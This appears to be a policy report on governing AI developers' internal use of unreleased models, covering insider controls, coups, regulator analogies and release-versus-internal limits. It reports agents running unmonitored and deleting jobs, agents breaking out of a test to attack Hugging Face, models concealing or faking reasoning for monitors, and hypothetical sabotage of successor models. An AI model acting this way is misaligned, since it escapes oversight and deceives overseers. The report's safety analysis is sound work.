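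Requiring a colleague's approval causes delays, especially at night or during an emergency. Busy colleagues may also approve requests without reading them, and two people who report to the same manager may both feel unable to refuse that manager. The requirement also has to be built into the software. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Its developer, xAI, said that someone had bypassed the company's review process and changed the chatbot's instructions without authorisation.

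### Logs, written reasons and vetting

Logs of who used which model, and for what, help only if someone reads them, and that person should be outside the team that did the work. Anthropic plans to collect the logs of all critical AI development in one place and use AI to search them for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models, a state it calls "eyes on everything".

Mowshowitz highlights an incident in Anthropic's August risk report in which an employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, which old instructions allowed to run without monitoring or permission checks. Anthropic noticed only because an agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. The company admitted that its monitoring still didn't cover all employees, or all use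 of its most sensitive computers. By the end of August, it was building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

Full logging reduces staff privacy, and the logs become worth stealing because they contain research secrets. Reviewers also cost money, and a review after the event can't recover stolen weights. Such reviews can still deter people and catch someone who is gradually testing what they can get away with.

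A log is easier to review if the user had to explain the request beforehand. Before using a version without safeguards, an employee would write down which safeguards need to be off, why, and for how long, so that a reviewer could compare the explanation with the log. This control probably takes the fewest resources, but employees can end up all giving the same explanation, and exploratory research is hard to describe in advance. Anthropic's plans required a written reason for access to weights. For other internal use, its October 2024 policy called for access controls combined with monitoring, instead of the intensive attack testing it required before general release.

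Vetting people before they get access delays hiring, can be intrusive, and can easily become a crude test of nationality, like the export controls of June 2026. It also can't predict what someone will do after a few years in the job. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends surveying staff about how tighter security would affect their work, and offering security teams support such as counselling and flexible working. If a developer ignores these burdens, its researchers may avoid the controls or leave for a less careful rival.

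Developers disclose little about how they vet staff or what warning signs they look for. Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that developers report these signs mainly to regulators, in confidence. This is reasonable, since a public list would help a thief avoid detection, but the public then has to rely on the regulator to read the reports critically.

### Protecting people who report problems

A colleague may notice misuse that doesn't appear in the logs, especially if the person misusing the model controls them. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the executive in charge of the policy and at least one other executive who doesn't report to that person. A board member must be able to receive complaints about the executive in charge. The board gets a summary every quarter. Anthropic also promises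 to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published an expanded reporting policy, which lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

Promises about non-disparagement matter because employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the requirement after it became public in May 2024 and caused an outcry.

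Staff also need legal protection for reporting problems, because a company can rewrite its own policy. But California's SB 53 leaves contractors out of its whistleblower protections. Contractors worked without filters on Anthropic's training platforms, so some of the people best placed to notice the missing filters would have had the least protection for reporting them. Senator Grassley introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

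Reporting channels also have drawbacks. Companies have to investigate complaints that turn out to be mistaken or malicious, and an employee may need to show a regulator confidential material to support a complaint. A secure way to submit such material makes an honest report less likely to lead to a leak.

### Models as insiders

In October 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat advanced models themselves as possible insider risks. According to The Next Web, he argued that a model, like any powerful insider, might make a mistake or fall under someone else's control, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task.

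The comparison is useful because agents often inherit the permissions of the employee who starts them. Anthropic's deleted jobs show what can happen when nobody narrows those permissions. But a company can't copy its rules for people exactly. An agent may take thousands of actions in a day, and a person who had to approve each one would either hold up the work or start approving actions without reading them. It makes more sense to require approval before an agent starts a sensitive task or gets new permissions.

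### Do developers' security standards cover insiders?

Anthropic's published security standard is meant to protect against some insiders, but not those with the most useful access. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is a set of protections designed for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Until May 2025, the only insiders its security standard explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working under the influence of a state. On 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion to "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights. Eight days later, the company announced that it had activated ASL-3 protections for the first time.

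Anthropic said the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, which tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal a model, so in its view they barely affected the risk. Its main concern about automated AI research was that models might sabotage the company from inside, which also doesn't require theft.

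The argument about numbers is weak because a single employee could post the weights online and give a model without safeguards to everyone who downloaded them, as the LLaMA leak showed. The number of potential thieves affects how likely a theft is, but has little bearing on how much harm would follow. Anthropic's argument is more convincing for an insider who sells a model to one buyer and wants it kept secret.

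The current policy, which took effect in July 2026, goes much further. It recommends that once models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, a developer should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the highest level of access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. The developer would probably need an internal usage policy and controls that stop everyone, "up to and including the company’s CEO", from getting around it.

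But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. Its own plans for models at that level include the central logs and research projects on stronger security. For now, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

Other developers are hard to compare with Anthropic. The research organisation RAND has a five-level scale of security for AI models, on which level 3 should stop most criminal groups and insider threats. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly that level. That rating may be too high if the developers' security standards don't cover some of the insiders who could do the most damage. Google DeepMind uses the RAND scale in its framework. OpenAI's framework gives few details of the extra security it requires for models with "Critical" capabilities.

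### When the insider runs the company

Anthropic's reference to its own chief executive reflects a concern that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. Anyone who has tried to seize a country illegally has needed the help of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could do much of their work instead, so a leader who controlled the AI would need far fewer willing human helpers.

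They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey one person. Someone inside a developer could secretly train a model to serve that person's interests, and the hidden loyalty could spread as the model helped to train its successors or as governments adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to models far better than anyone else's at cyberattacks, military strategy and weapons design. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access are problems of internal use because they depend on what people can do to or with a model before outsiders see it. Stix and colleagues also warn that AI research behind closed doors could let a company gain, undetected, enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

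No known incident resembles a coup of this kind, and there are good reasons to doubt that one is close. An AI company has no army, and even a very capable model can't occupy a parliament. Competitors are often only months behind, and so many employees work with the best models that a plot would be hard to hide. These objections are strongest today and would weaken if models did most of the research, so that a company needed fewer staff and its lead grew, or if armed forces came to rely on the company's systems. A plot might also begin in government, with the developer as a supplier.

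Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and tighten security to prevent unauthorised access to versions without safeguards. Anthropic has adopted something like the first recommendation. In its constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, the company tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals could restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers and officials used to provide. But a person who can retrain the model may be able to remove the refusal, and helpful-only versions may never have had it, so the company still needs controls on people.

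Forethought also wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent organisations, so that no small group has them alone. This conflicts with the usual advice on preventing theft, because every additional user is another possible source of leaks. A developer could reduce the conflict by giving outsiders supervised access to the model and keeping the weights to itself.

Stix and colleagues propose that each developer have a board to oversee decisions about internal use and a team to monitor that use and enforce the rules. These would help against a rogue employee but would do little to restrain a chief executive who could appoint and dismiss their members.

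### How two financial regulators restricted their own staff

Financial regulators have faced a similar problem, because their staff learn valuable secrets and their leaders learn the most. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the law against insider trading, which means buying or selling shares on the basis of confidential information. In March 2009 its Inspector General, David Kotz, reported that two SEC enforcement lawyers had traded shares frequently and raised suspicions of insider trading, though the report did not establish that it had occurred. Kotz also found that the SEC had no real system for preventing insider trading by its staff. Employees reported their own trades, and nobody checked the reports against brokers' records.

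Rules that the SEC adopted in 2010 require its employees to get clearance before they trade and generally to hold a security for at least six months. Employees may not trade in a company that the SEC is investigating, even if they don't know about the investigation. Their brokers must send duplicate statements to the SEC, so it no longer has to rely on employees to report what they bought.

The new records also made it possible for outsiders to study the trades. In 2014 the accounting researchers Shivaram Rajgopal and Roger White found that SEC employees had been unusually good at selling shares before prices fell, including shares in companies the SEC was about to take action against. The SEC replied that its own rules had forced staff to sell some of these shares before they worked on a case. If so, a rule meant to prevent conflicts of interest caused some of the well-timed sales. The study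 doesn't show that employees cheated.

In 2020, the trading rules at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, were too loose to prevent apparent conflicts of interest among its senior officials. The rules limited officials' ownership of bank shares and their trading around policy meetings. In September 2021, financial disclosures showed that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made share trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, while the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in property investments while the Fed was buying mortgage bonds. Both announced their departures that month. The Fed's Inspector General later found that neither had broken the law or the Fed's trading rules, but that their trades had created an appearance of a conflict of interest.

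The Fed adopted stricter trading rules in February 2022. Senior officials may no longer buy individual shares. Before trading the investments they're still allowed, they must get approval and give 45 days' notice, which they can't withdraw. They must hold what they buy for at least a year, and they may not trade when markets are under severe stress. The notice period works because an official can rarely know what confidential information will be worth in 45 days, and can't cancel the trade if the news turns out differently.

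Breaches still came to light. In October 2022, Raphael Bostic, president of the Atlanta Fed, disclosed that outside managers had traded for him during periods when officials were barred from trading.

### What would work for access to models?

Advance clearance transfers well to AI developers if the person who grants it is outside the applicant's team. Researchers may use a model hundreds of times a day, so a developer could approve a role or project for a fixed time instead of approving each use. Flat prohibitions also transfer. Under one, the SEC doesn't have to prove what an employee knew about an investigation, and a developer that banned all unlogged use of helpful-only models would not have to prove what someone had intended.

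The brokers' statements are the most valuable feature and the hardest to copy. A broker is independent of both the employee and the SEC, but a developer runs the systems that record its own staff's use of models. Its most senior engineers may be able to alter those records. The developer could send copies of the records to storage that no single employee can change, and let an outside auditor check a sample. Leaders can also face stricter limits than junior staff, as they do under the Fed's rules. Under a similar rule, a developer's chief executive who wanted a version of a model without safeguards would need approval from someone they can't dismiss.

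The Fed's delays would work poorly for model access. An official can usually wait 45 days to sell an investment, but a researcher investigating a dangerous model may need access the same afternoon. Some proposals would impose waiting periods on using new models for AI R&D, but those would restrict a type of work, not individual staff. A minimum holding period also makes no sense for access, because access should end as soon as the job is done.

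Penalties after the event are also less useful for AI. A regulator can punish an improper trade and often recover the profit, but nobody can recover weights that someone has posted online. Controls on weights therefore have to prevent leaks, while logs and penalties are better suited to the misuse of models that stay inside the company. Even for that misuse, the regulators had an advantage because their staff faced insider-trading law, which outside prosecutors could enforce. A chief executive who uses an unreleased model without its safeguards may be breaking only company policy.

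## Why might internal use need limits as strict as release, or stricter?

People inside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing new frontier models and reserve them for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models. Holding a model back keeps it from strangers who would misuse it, but an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The four main arguments for limiting internal use at least as strictly as release support different kinds of rules.

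### A misaligned model could shape its successors

Stix and colleagues described in 2025 how a company could lose control of its models without releasing any of them. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, builds on a similar concern. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers use new models for AI R&D before release, and so before any test tied to release.
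2. A misaligned model doing this work can influence the goals of the models it helps to build.
3. A successor capable enough to be dangerous may also be capable of getting past the tests at release.
4. A check at release may therefore come too late, so developers need one before a model does AI R&D.

The danger comes from the access the work requires. A model helping to train its successor needs computing power and the company's code, and Stix and colleagues think it might also get permission to change the successor's weights, training or oversight. For example, Patel writes that a rogue group of agents with such access could corrupt the training data for future models, or leave weaknesses in test environments so that the next generation could escape.

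The AI Futures post describes a repeating cycle in which a company uses one model internally to build a better one, releases it, and then uses it to build the next. Even if a takeover happened only after a release, the earlier internal work would have caused it. In *AI 2027*, the project's fictional scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI R&D in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to that successor, so a later safety test would achieve little. The post also predicts that release tests will fail for more ordinary reasons, such as a very capable model faking good behaviour or competition pushing the company to release it anyway.

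Developers use AI heavily in their research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were doing 3.1 days of work for every day that a person worked. Anthropic's 24-hour review shows that a company can test a model before staff use it, but none of the three state laws requires such a test.

There is much less evidence that a model can pass on its goals. No developer has reported a model deliberately changing the goals of its successor. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, a much shorter-term aim. A hidden goal would also have to survive the successor's training and any review by people or other models. The post claims that the goals of the model doing the research determine the goals of later models, which is too strong while people still direct and check that research. But even without meaning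 to, a model could teach its successor to cheat by writing careless training tasks that reward cheating.

The doubts about release tests are better supported. Anthropic's usual checks failed to reveal how recklessly Mythos 5 could behave, and Anthropic did not conclude that the model had been hiding this. Mills' anonymous sources say the most advanced internal models have sometimes concealed their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for monitors to read. If they are right, later tests will be even less reliable.

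One objection is that developers learn about a model's flaws by using it. Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour appeared only after staff started using it. The AI Futures post accepts that this objection has some merit but favours using models in lower-stakes settings first. That seems a good answer, because staff can learn a lot by having a model fix ordinary software, without giving it access to training runs.

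The argument supports stricter rules for internal use than for release only in AI R&D, especially for permission to change training code, training data or monitoring. It does not justify tighter limits on a model that summarises staff meetings than on one that summarises a customer's meetings. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, so there may be little time to write the rules.

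Some of the reasoning also applies to training. The AI Futures post points out that a model too dangerous to use might also be too dangerous to train, since it could escape or persuade people to deploy it. Amodei's proposed principles would have companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block training, internal use or release. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects disputes over such decisions because nobody can measure the risks well, but still prefers this approach to trusting companies to judge their own work in the public interest.

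### If the public can't trust a model, can its developer?

Patel argues that developers should not be able to call a model too dangerous for the public while using it to build something more powerful. The argument can be set out like this:

1. A developer holds a model back because it doesn't trust the model's behaviour or its own ability to monitor it.
2. The problems a developer must solve before release are a subset of those it must solve before the model builds its successor.
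3. A failure during AI R&D would be worse than a failure after release.
4. A developer that doesn't trust a model enough to release it should therefore not use it to build a successor.

Patel compares the current practice to deciding that a pit bull is too dangerous for the park and leaving it at home with a baby. A week earlier, Brinton made a similar case in *If it's not safe for the public*, proposing that developers use only publicly released models for their internal research. Patel would give companies time to build safeguards before they release a model, and would let the public version have more safeguards than the internal one. Under Patel's rule, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI R&D once Fable had been available to the public for long enough.

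The claim about subsets is the weakest part. Patel defends it by arguing that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch agents sabotaging the next model. But these are different failures. The first is misuse, in which a person wants to do harm and gets the model to help, and the second is misalignment, in which the model does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted.

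A model could be honest and try to do what its developer intends, but still be easy to trick. It would be dangerous to release, because a determined stranger could trick it into helping with a weapon, but it might be fairly safe for researchers who don't want to build one to use. So the problems a developer has to solve for release are not strictly a subset of those it has to solve for AI R&D, which might not require a model to resist millions of anonymous users.

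Misuse and sabotage also need different monitoring. A misuse filter looks for dangerous subjects, while sabotage could be a small change to ordinary code, made in response to an innocent request. In the Mythos 5 break-in, for instance, Anthropic's cyber classifiers would have worked where its monitor of the model's reasoning would have failed. A company can do well at one kind of monitoring and badly at the other. This is a problem for Patel's claim, but also a reason not to assume that a model with good public filters is ready to do AI R&D.

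Internal use still carries many of the same risks as public release. Agents inside a company read web pages and messages from other agents, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. A model that strangers can persuade to break its rules might also break them because of something it reads there. People the developer hasn't vetted can also gain access to internal models, as Anthropic discovered when outsiders reached Mythos Preview through a contractor.

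AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, restates the argument without relying on subsets. In this version, a developer should take the lower-stakes risk, release, before the higher-stakes one, use in AI R&D, and if it can't justify the first, it certainly can't justify the second. This is simpler, but it compares only how bad the two disasters would be, and expected harm also depends on how likely each one is. If a disaster in AI R&D were 100 times worse than one after release but 1,000 times less likely, release would carry ten times the expected harm. Nobody knows the real figures, and someone who thinks a failure in AI R&D could be permanent and worldwide might reasonably refuse to accept even a very small chance of one.

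The strength of Patel's argument therefore depends on why the developer is holding the model back. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview mainly because of what other people might do with its hacking ability, and the argument is fairly weak in that case. It is strong for the models Mills describes. According to her sources, they have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, which is a fault in the model that remains when the user is an employee.

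There is a case for holding AI R&D to a risk standard at least as strict as the one for release, but it doesn't support putting the same filters on both. Under that standard, a developer that withheld a model would have to say whether it distrusted the users or the model. If it distrusted the model, it would need to explain why the same fault was acceptable in internal use.

Patel also hopes that time in public use would help show whether a model was safe enough for AI R&D. AdamYedidia, who otherwise found the essay persuasive, doubts that a public period without trouble would be much evidence of that. Patel's proposal adds to the doubt because it would allow released models to refuse frontier AI research. If they did, customers would never see how the models behaved when doing the work that worries Patel most.

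### Restricting only release widens the gap

Suppose a law delays a model's release by three months but leaves internal use alone. The developer's staff keep using the model and may have a better one by the time the public gets it. The AI Futures post argues that this gap concentrates power in the company and leaves everyone else less time to understand and respond to the technology. It concludes that nobody should delay release without also slowing development and internal use. This conclusion assumes that the rules delay release, that progress continues inside the company in the meantime, and that a wider gap does more harm than the delay prevents.

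The gap between internal use and public release has not clearly grown in calendar time. Stix and colleagues collected a few early examples. OpenAI held back GPT-4 for six months and Voice Engine, a speech generator, for more than a year. An Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT launched. The gap between Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview and its release of Fable 5 was 105 days, shorter than any of these.

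The gap in capability depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the lead. METR's November assessment found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. At twice the pace, a 105-day lead represents as much progress as a 210-day lead did before. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the lead would be equivalent to between about 115 and 305 days at the earlier pace. When METR includes other companies' models, the estimate falls to 1.4 times, or about 147 days.

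Using a chart in the same assessment, Brinton calculated that Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about 5 points on AECI, the chart's capability index, from late February to late September 2026. The average rises to 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Fable 5 was unavailable. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it, so any small team with earlier access had a longer lead. Five points is hard to explain in everyday terms, and the figure covers only one company for seven months. It is more useful as a baseline for judging whether the gap grows.

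Mills' sources say that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, but they give no measurements. There have been public signs of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

Release rules have probably caused little of the gap so far, since Anthropic held Mythos Preview back voluntarily and the export controls on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. The AI Futures post also raises a concern about California's SB 53, but a developer can meet that law's reporting duty with the kind of system card it already publishes. The post's concern about liability is more serious in principle. If companies had to pay for harm their models caused, they might delay release and keep using the models themselves, on the assumption that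 internal use doesn't directly harm anyone. That assumption no longer holds after the Hugging Face break-in.

Commercial incentives could widen the gap even if the law didn't. Before a release, a company has to build filters and interfaces, secure its arrangements with cloud partners, and train the model for tasks that don't help AI research, such as making slides. Patel expects these costs to rise as models improve, and income from customers to become less important than reaching superintelligence first. In a passage quoted by AdamYedidia, Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates,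 and they suggest that internal use is becoming more important to Anthropic, but not that the company is about to stop serving customers.

A lead is valuable to the company that has it. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said that before its general release, the company's Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage." Liberty reports that he also said Astra had raised the team's productivity so much that it brought some plans forward by six months. This is good evidence of commercial advantage, but a faster product schedule is far less than the political power that the AI Futures post warns about.

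The public's lack of information is easier to demonstrate. Even METR had to leave most of its best evidence out of its November report. Better disclosure could reduce this problem without releasing any models. The AI Futures post says disclosure or a limited release would probably not be enough, because people understand what a model can do by using it. It also favors giving outsiders access to strong models for safety research and for helping people coordinate, and disclosure can't provide those benefits.

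Releasing models sooner would close the gap, but it has drawbacks. People could misuse the models, and competitors could use them for their own AI research or train other models on their output. The AI Futures post says that helping competitors may be the largest drawback. Its guess is that the benefits are greater, but that guess is far from a confident one.

The worry about power therefore supports either slower internal use or faster release, but gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It also doesn't help determine what safeguards internal models should have. The worry about ignorance supports only disclosure, provided the reports come early enough for governments to act.

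### Developers would learn from following their own rules

AI developers write many of the restrictions that their customers face, but their own staff often work without them. One argument for equal limits is that staff working under the same restrictions would notice faults sooner, and the company would have a stronger reason to fix them.

Fable 5's classifiers are a good example, because some of their interventions may affect people doing legitimate work, such as biologists or security engineers. Customers can complain, but their complaints may wait in a queue. An Anthropic employee who kept losing access to the stronger model halfway through a harmless task could go directly to the team responsible.

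Staff would learn much less about the attacks that the classifiers miss, because they don't normally try to get around the classifiers. If a safeguard annoyed them, they might also weaken it for everyone. Congress mostly kept its workplace laws once it had to obey them, but changing a law takes a public vote, whereas a company can loosen a filter without telling anyone.

Some restrictions also have a purpose that wouldn't apply to the developer. For example, Fable 5's block on frontier AI development is meant to avoid speeding up less careful developers. Applying it to Anthropic's own researchers would stop most of their work and teach them little. Whether Anthropic deserves the exemption depends on how good its safeguards are, which an outside evaluator should judge.

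Kwon and Casper argue that internal use lacks the accountability that comes with public release. When a released system has problems, users report them, researchers and journalists investigate, and competitors take notice, and companies often respond by improving the system. Internal use produces none of these signals, although it helps determine which models the public will get and when. Regulators therefore need information to begin overseeing a company but can often get it only through oversight. Regular disclosure to a regulator would solve this problem, but making employees use the public filters wouldn't, since any complaints would stay inside the company.

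Still, the argument from experience is the only one of the four that supports identical rules, and it works best for ordinary office work. A developer could give staff the public version of a model by default and require them to request any other version.

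## Why might internal use need lighter or different limits?

An outsider needs only an account to misuse a released model, but to misuse an unreleased one they would have to get a job with the developer or a contractor, or take over an insider's access. Kwon and Casper partly attribute the weaker safeguards on internal systems to this difference. The company controls the environment and knows its users, so it accepts some extra risk in return for a model that does more.

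### How many people can reach the model

Some made-up numbers show how much the number of users can matter. Suppose one person in a million would use a model to attempt a serious attack. Ten million customers would include ten such people. If each tried once and the public filters stopped 99% of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 0.1. Among 2,000 employees using a model with no filters, the expected number would be 0.002. Public release would therefore lead to 50 times as many expected successes as internal use, despite its better safeguards.

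The calculation assumes that employees are no more likely than customers to be hostile. Vetting should make them less likely to be, but a foreign intelligence service that wants a model will try to recruit someone who already has access. If one employee in 10,000 were hostile, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.2, twice the figure for the public. An unreleased model may also be more capable, so each attack could do more damage. And internal users are not always few or well known to the developer. Anthropic's filters were off for about 50,000 contractors, and it had relied on other firms to vet them.

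The number of users matters much less when the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. One employee can start hundreds of agents, and the harm they can do depends on what they can access.

A developer can take the lower exposure of internal use into account without exempting itself from restrictions. Maheshwari and colleagues want it to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems and other tools already create. Letting employees use the same version as the public would need little justification, while a version with more ability, wider access or fewer filters would need more. The weakness of this standard is that whenever any company releases a riskier model, every developer can justify more risk from internal use.

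### A developer has to run a model to learn what is wrong with it

Many safety tests work only with safeguards off. In a trial on virology protocols, Anthropic compared people using a helpful-only version of Mythos Preview with people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and people with no AI help. Researchers also use "honeypot" tests, which give a model what looks like an unwatched chance to act against its developer. If a safeguard blocked the model, the researchers would not learn what it would have done.

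The need for testing justifies turning safeguards off only while a test lasts. It doesn't justify letting staff use the same version for product code. Testing also doesn't always take months. Maheshwari and colleagues note that METR had three weeks with GPT-5 before its release, although OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer.

Testing can itself cause harm, as when OpenAI's agents left their test environment. Any exemption from the filters should therefore require containment and monitoring instead.

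It is harder to decide what counts as testing, because the same activity can be both research and ordinary work. Under a broad legal exemption for research, a developer could call almost anything research, but an exemption that is too narrow could burden or discourage genuine experiments.

Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does instead of what the company calls it. Those duties could depend on whether the organisation relies on the system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The last criterion would also cover most of the dangerous tests. Requiring companies to contain those tests would be reasonable, but requiring them to turn the filters back on would be self-defeating.

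### Time for defenders

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations first, which let them look for flaws in their software and fix them before attackers had a comparable tool. This head start helps only if they fix the flaws quickly, and it ends when someone else builds, steals or releases a similar model.

*Beware delaying public deployment* generally favours a small gap between internal and public models, but accepts that delaying release can be a good strategy against misuse. It suggests that the best way to limit catastrophic misuse, at least for the next few years, may be never to release a model that pushes the frontier, so that defenders stay as far ahead as possible. But a company would need discipline to keep doing this and would lose a lot of income. If public models later took a large jump in ability, society might be less prepared than if they had improved gradually.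 The post concludes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has an unclear effect over roughly one to five years, and is probably harmful in the long run.

Release also helps defenders whom the developer didn't choose. Project Glasswing reached roughly 200 organisations, which leaves out most of the hospitals, councils and small companies that attackers might target. Leaving them out is a real drawback in hacking, because attackers and defenders need the same skills. According to the post, attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology, but a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting defenders much. The case for holding a model back is therefore stronger when its main danger is hacking than when a filter could deal with the danger.

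This argument supports restricting release, but it doesn't show that staff need fewer limits. Defenders benefit when they have the model or when the developer uses it to find flaws for them, but not when the developer's researchers use it to train a successor.

### Should the strongest models stay inside?

People inside Anthropic and OpenAI are debating a much longer delay, in which the companies would reserve future frontier models for internal use. Mills spoke to more than two dozen sources about the debate for a report that Axios published on 24 November 2026. Under this approach, the companies could still offer outsiders products for business, science and mathematics. Other insiders doubted that anyone could solve the control problem and thought the companies should stop training new models entirely.

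Keeping a model internal makes sense if the main danger is misuse by outsiders. But most of the dangers that Mills' sources described, such as hidden reasoning and failures of containment, come from the model itself. One researcher feared that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and a model could do this to its developer without being released. These dangers are better reasons to limit training and internal use than to limit release alone.

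Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, which is consistent with these dangers. Its spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

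Some employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. Keeping models internal would remove the temptation to sell a dangerous model for income, but not the temptation to use it to get ahead.

### Can anyone enforce a rule on internal work?

Unlike a public release, internal use may have no clear start date. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move gradually from experiments to work that the company relies on. Staff may also copy one assessed system into several versions and adapt each for a different job. A law that requires a test "before deployment" would leave the company to decide when deployment began. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for publicly reporting on models that developers use internally for privileged tasks.

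As a partial solution, Maheshwari and colleagues propose basing the duty on a change in risk instead of a date. A developer would compare each internal system with the riskiest model it has released, and report the system if it was more capable, had fewer safety features, or came from a new kind of training that made misalignment harder to rule out. Fixing a bug or adding one tool would not normally require a report. If a change undermined the developer's previous argument that its internal use was safe, the developer would have 14 days to submit a new one. Otherwise it would report every three months, in case many small changes had added up to a large one.

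The developer would still make the comparison itself. Kwon and Casper discuss a more mechanical rule, under which a company's duties would begin once it had used a set total amount of computing to run a model. A regulator could verify this more easily, but computing is a poor measure of danger, because a model could use a lot of it on harmless office work and very little to copy its own weights.

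Penalties raise a similar difficulty. One option Kwon and Casper list is to restrict a company's releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the rules. This would be a serious threat to a company that depends on customers, but a weaker one to a company that cares more about using its best model for its own research. Also, if the regulator usually couldn't detect violations, the rule would mainly slow down the companies that obeyed it. That is a good reason to begin with duties that leave records, such as logging who used a model and with which safeguards.

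Those records can be sensitive, but other industries already share secrets with their regulators. Kwon and Casper point to nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. Secrecy is a poor reason not to write a report, though it can justify limiting who reads it.

### Rivals and China

Because a strong internal model speeds up research, a limit on its use could set a leading company back further than the lost days alone would. If an American law applied to every developer in the country, none of them would fall behind the others, but it would not bind developers in China, who could keep working while American ones waited.

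This is a strong objection to long waiting periods but a weaker one to most other limits. A wait stops some of the research outright. Monitoring agents and narrowing their permissions cost money and cause some delay, but the research continues.

Weak internal controls could also cause the leading country to lose its lead. Kwon and Casper warn that foreign states may make internal models a priority for their spies, and that competition discourages companies from paying for slow, expensive protections such as development systems cut off from the internet. A rival that copied the weights would benefit from the research without doing it. Rules on internal security therefore help the leading country stay ahead, even if they slow its companies a little.

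Releasing a model helps rivals too, so a government that cared only about staying ahead would have reason to restrict release but not internal use. That policy would also give the leading company the most power over everyone else.

### Contained use and deliberate release in European law

Since 1990, European law has had separate directives for contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms and for releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment. The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* (2009), the current law on contained use, covers growing, storing, transporting or otherwise using modified bacteria, viruses and similar organisms behind measures that limit their contact with people and the environment.

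Before starting, the user assesses the risk and puts the work in one of four classes, each with its own level of containment. If the class is in doubt, the user must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence supports weaker ones. The user must also notify the authority before first using any premises for this work.

| Class | Risk | Further steps before work starts |
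|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | None, but the user keeps a record of each assessment |
| 2 | Low | Notify the authority; start at once if the premises are already cleared for class 2 or higher, otherwise after 45 days unless the authority objects |
| 3 | Moderate | Get written consent; the authority has 45 days to decide if it has already approved such work there, otherwise 90 |
| 4 | High | Same as class 3 |

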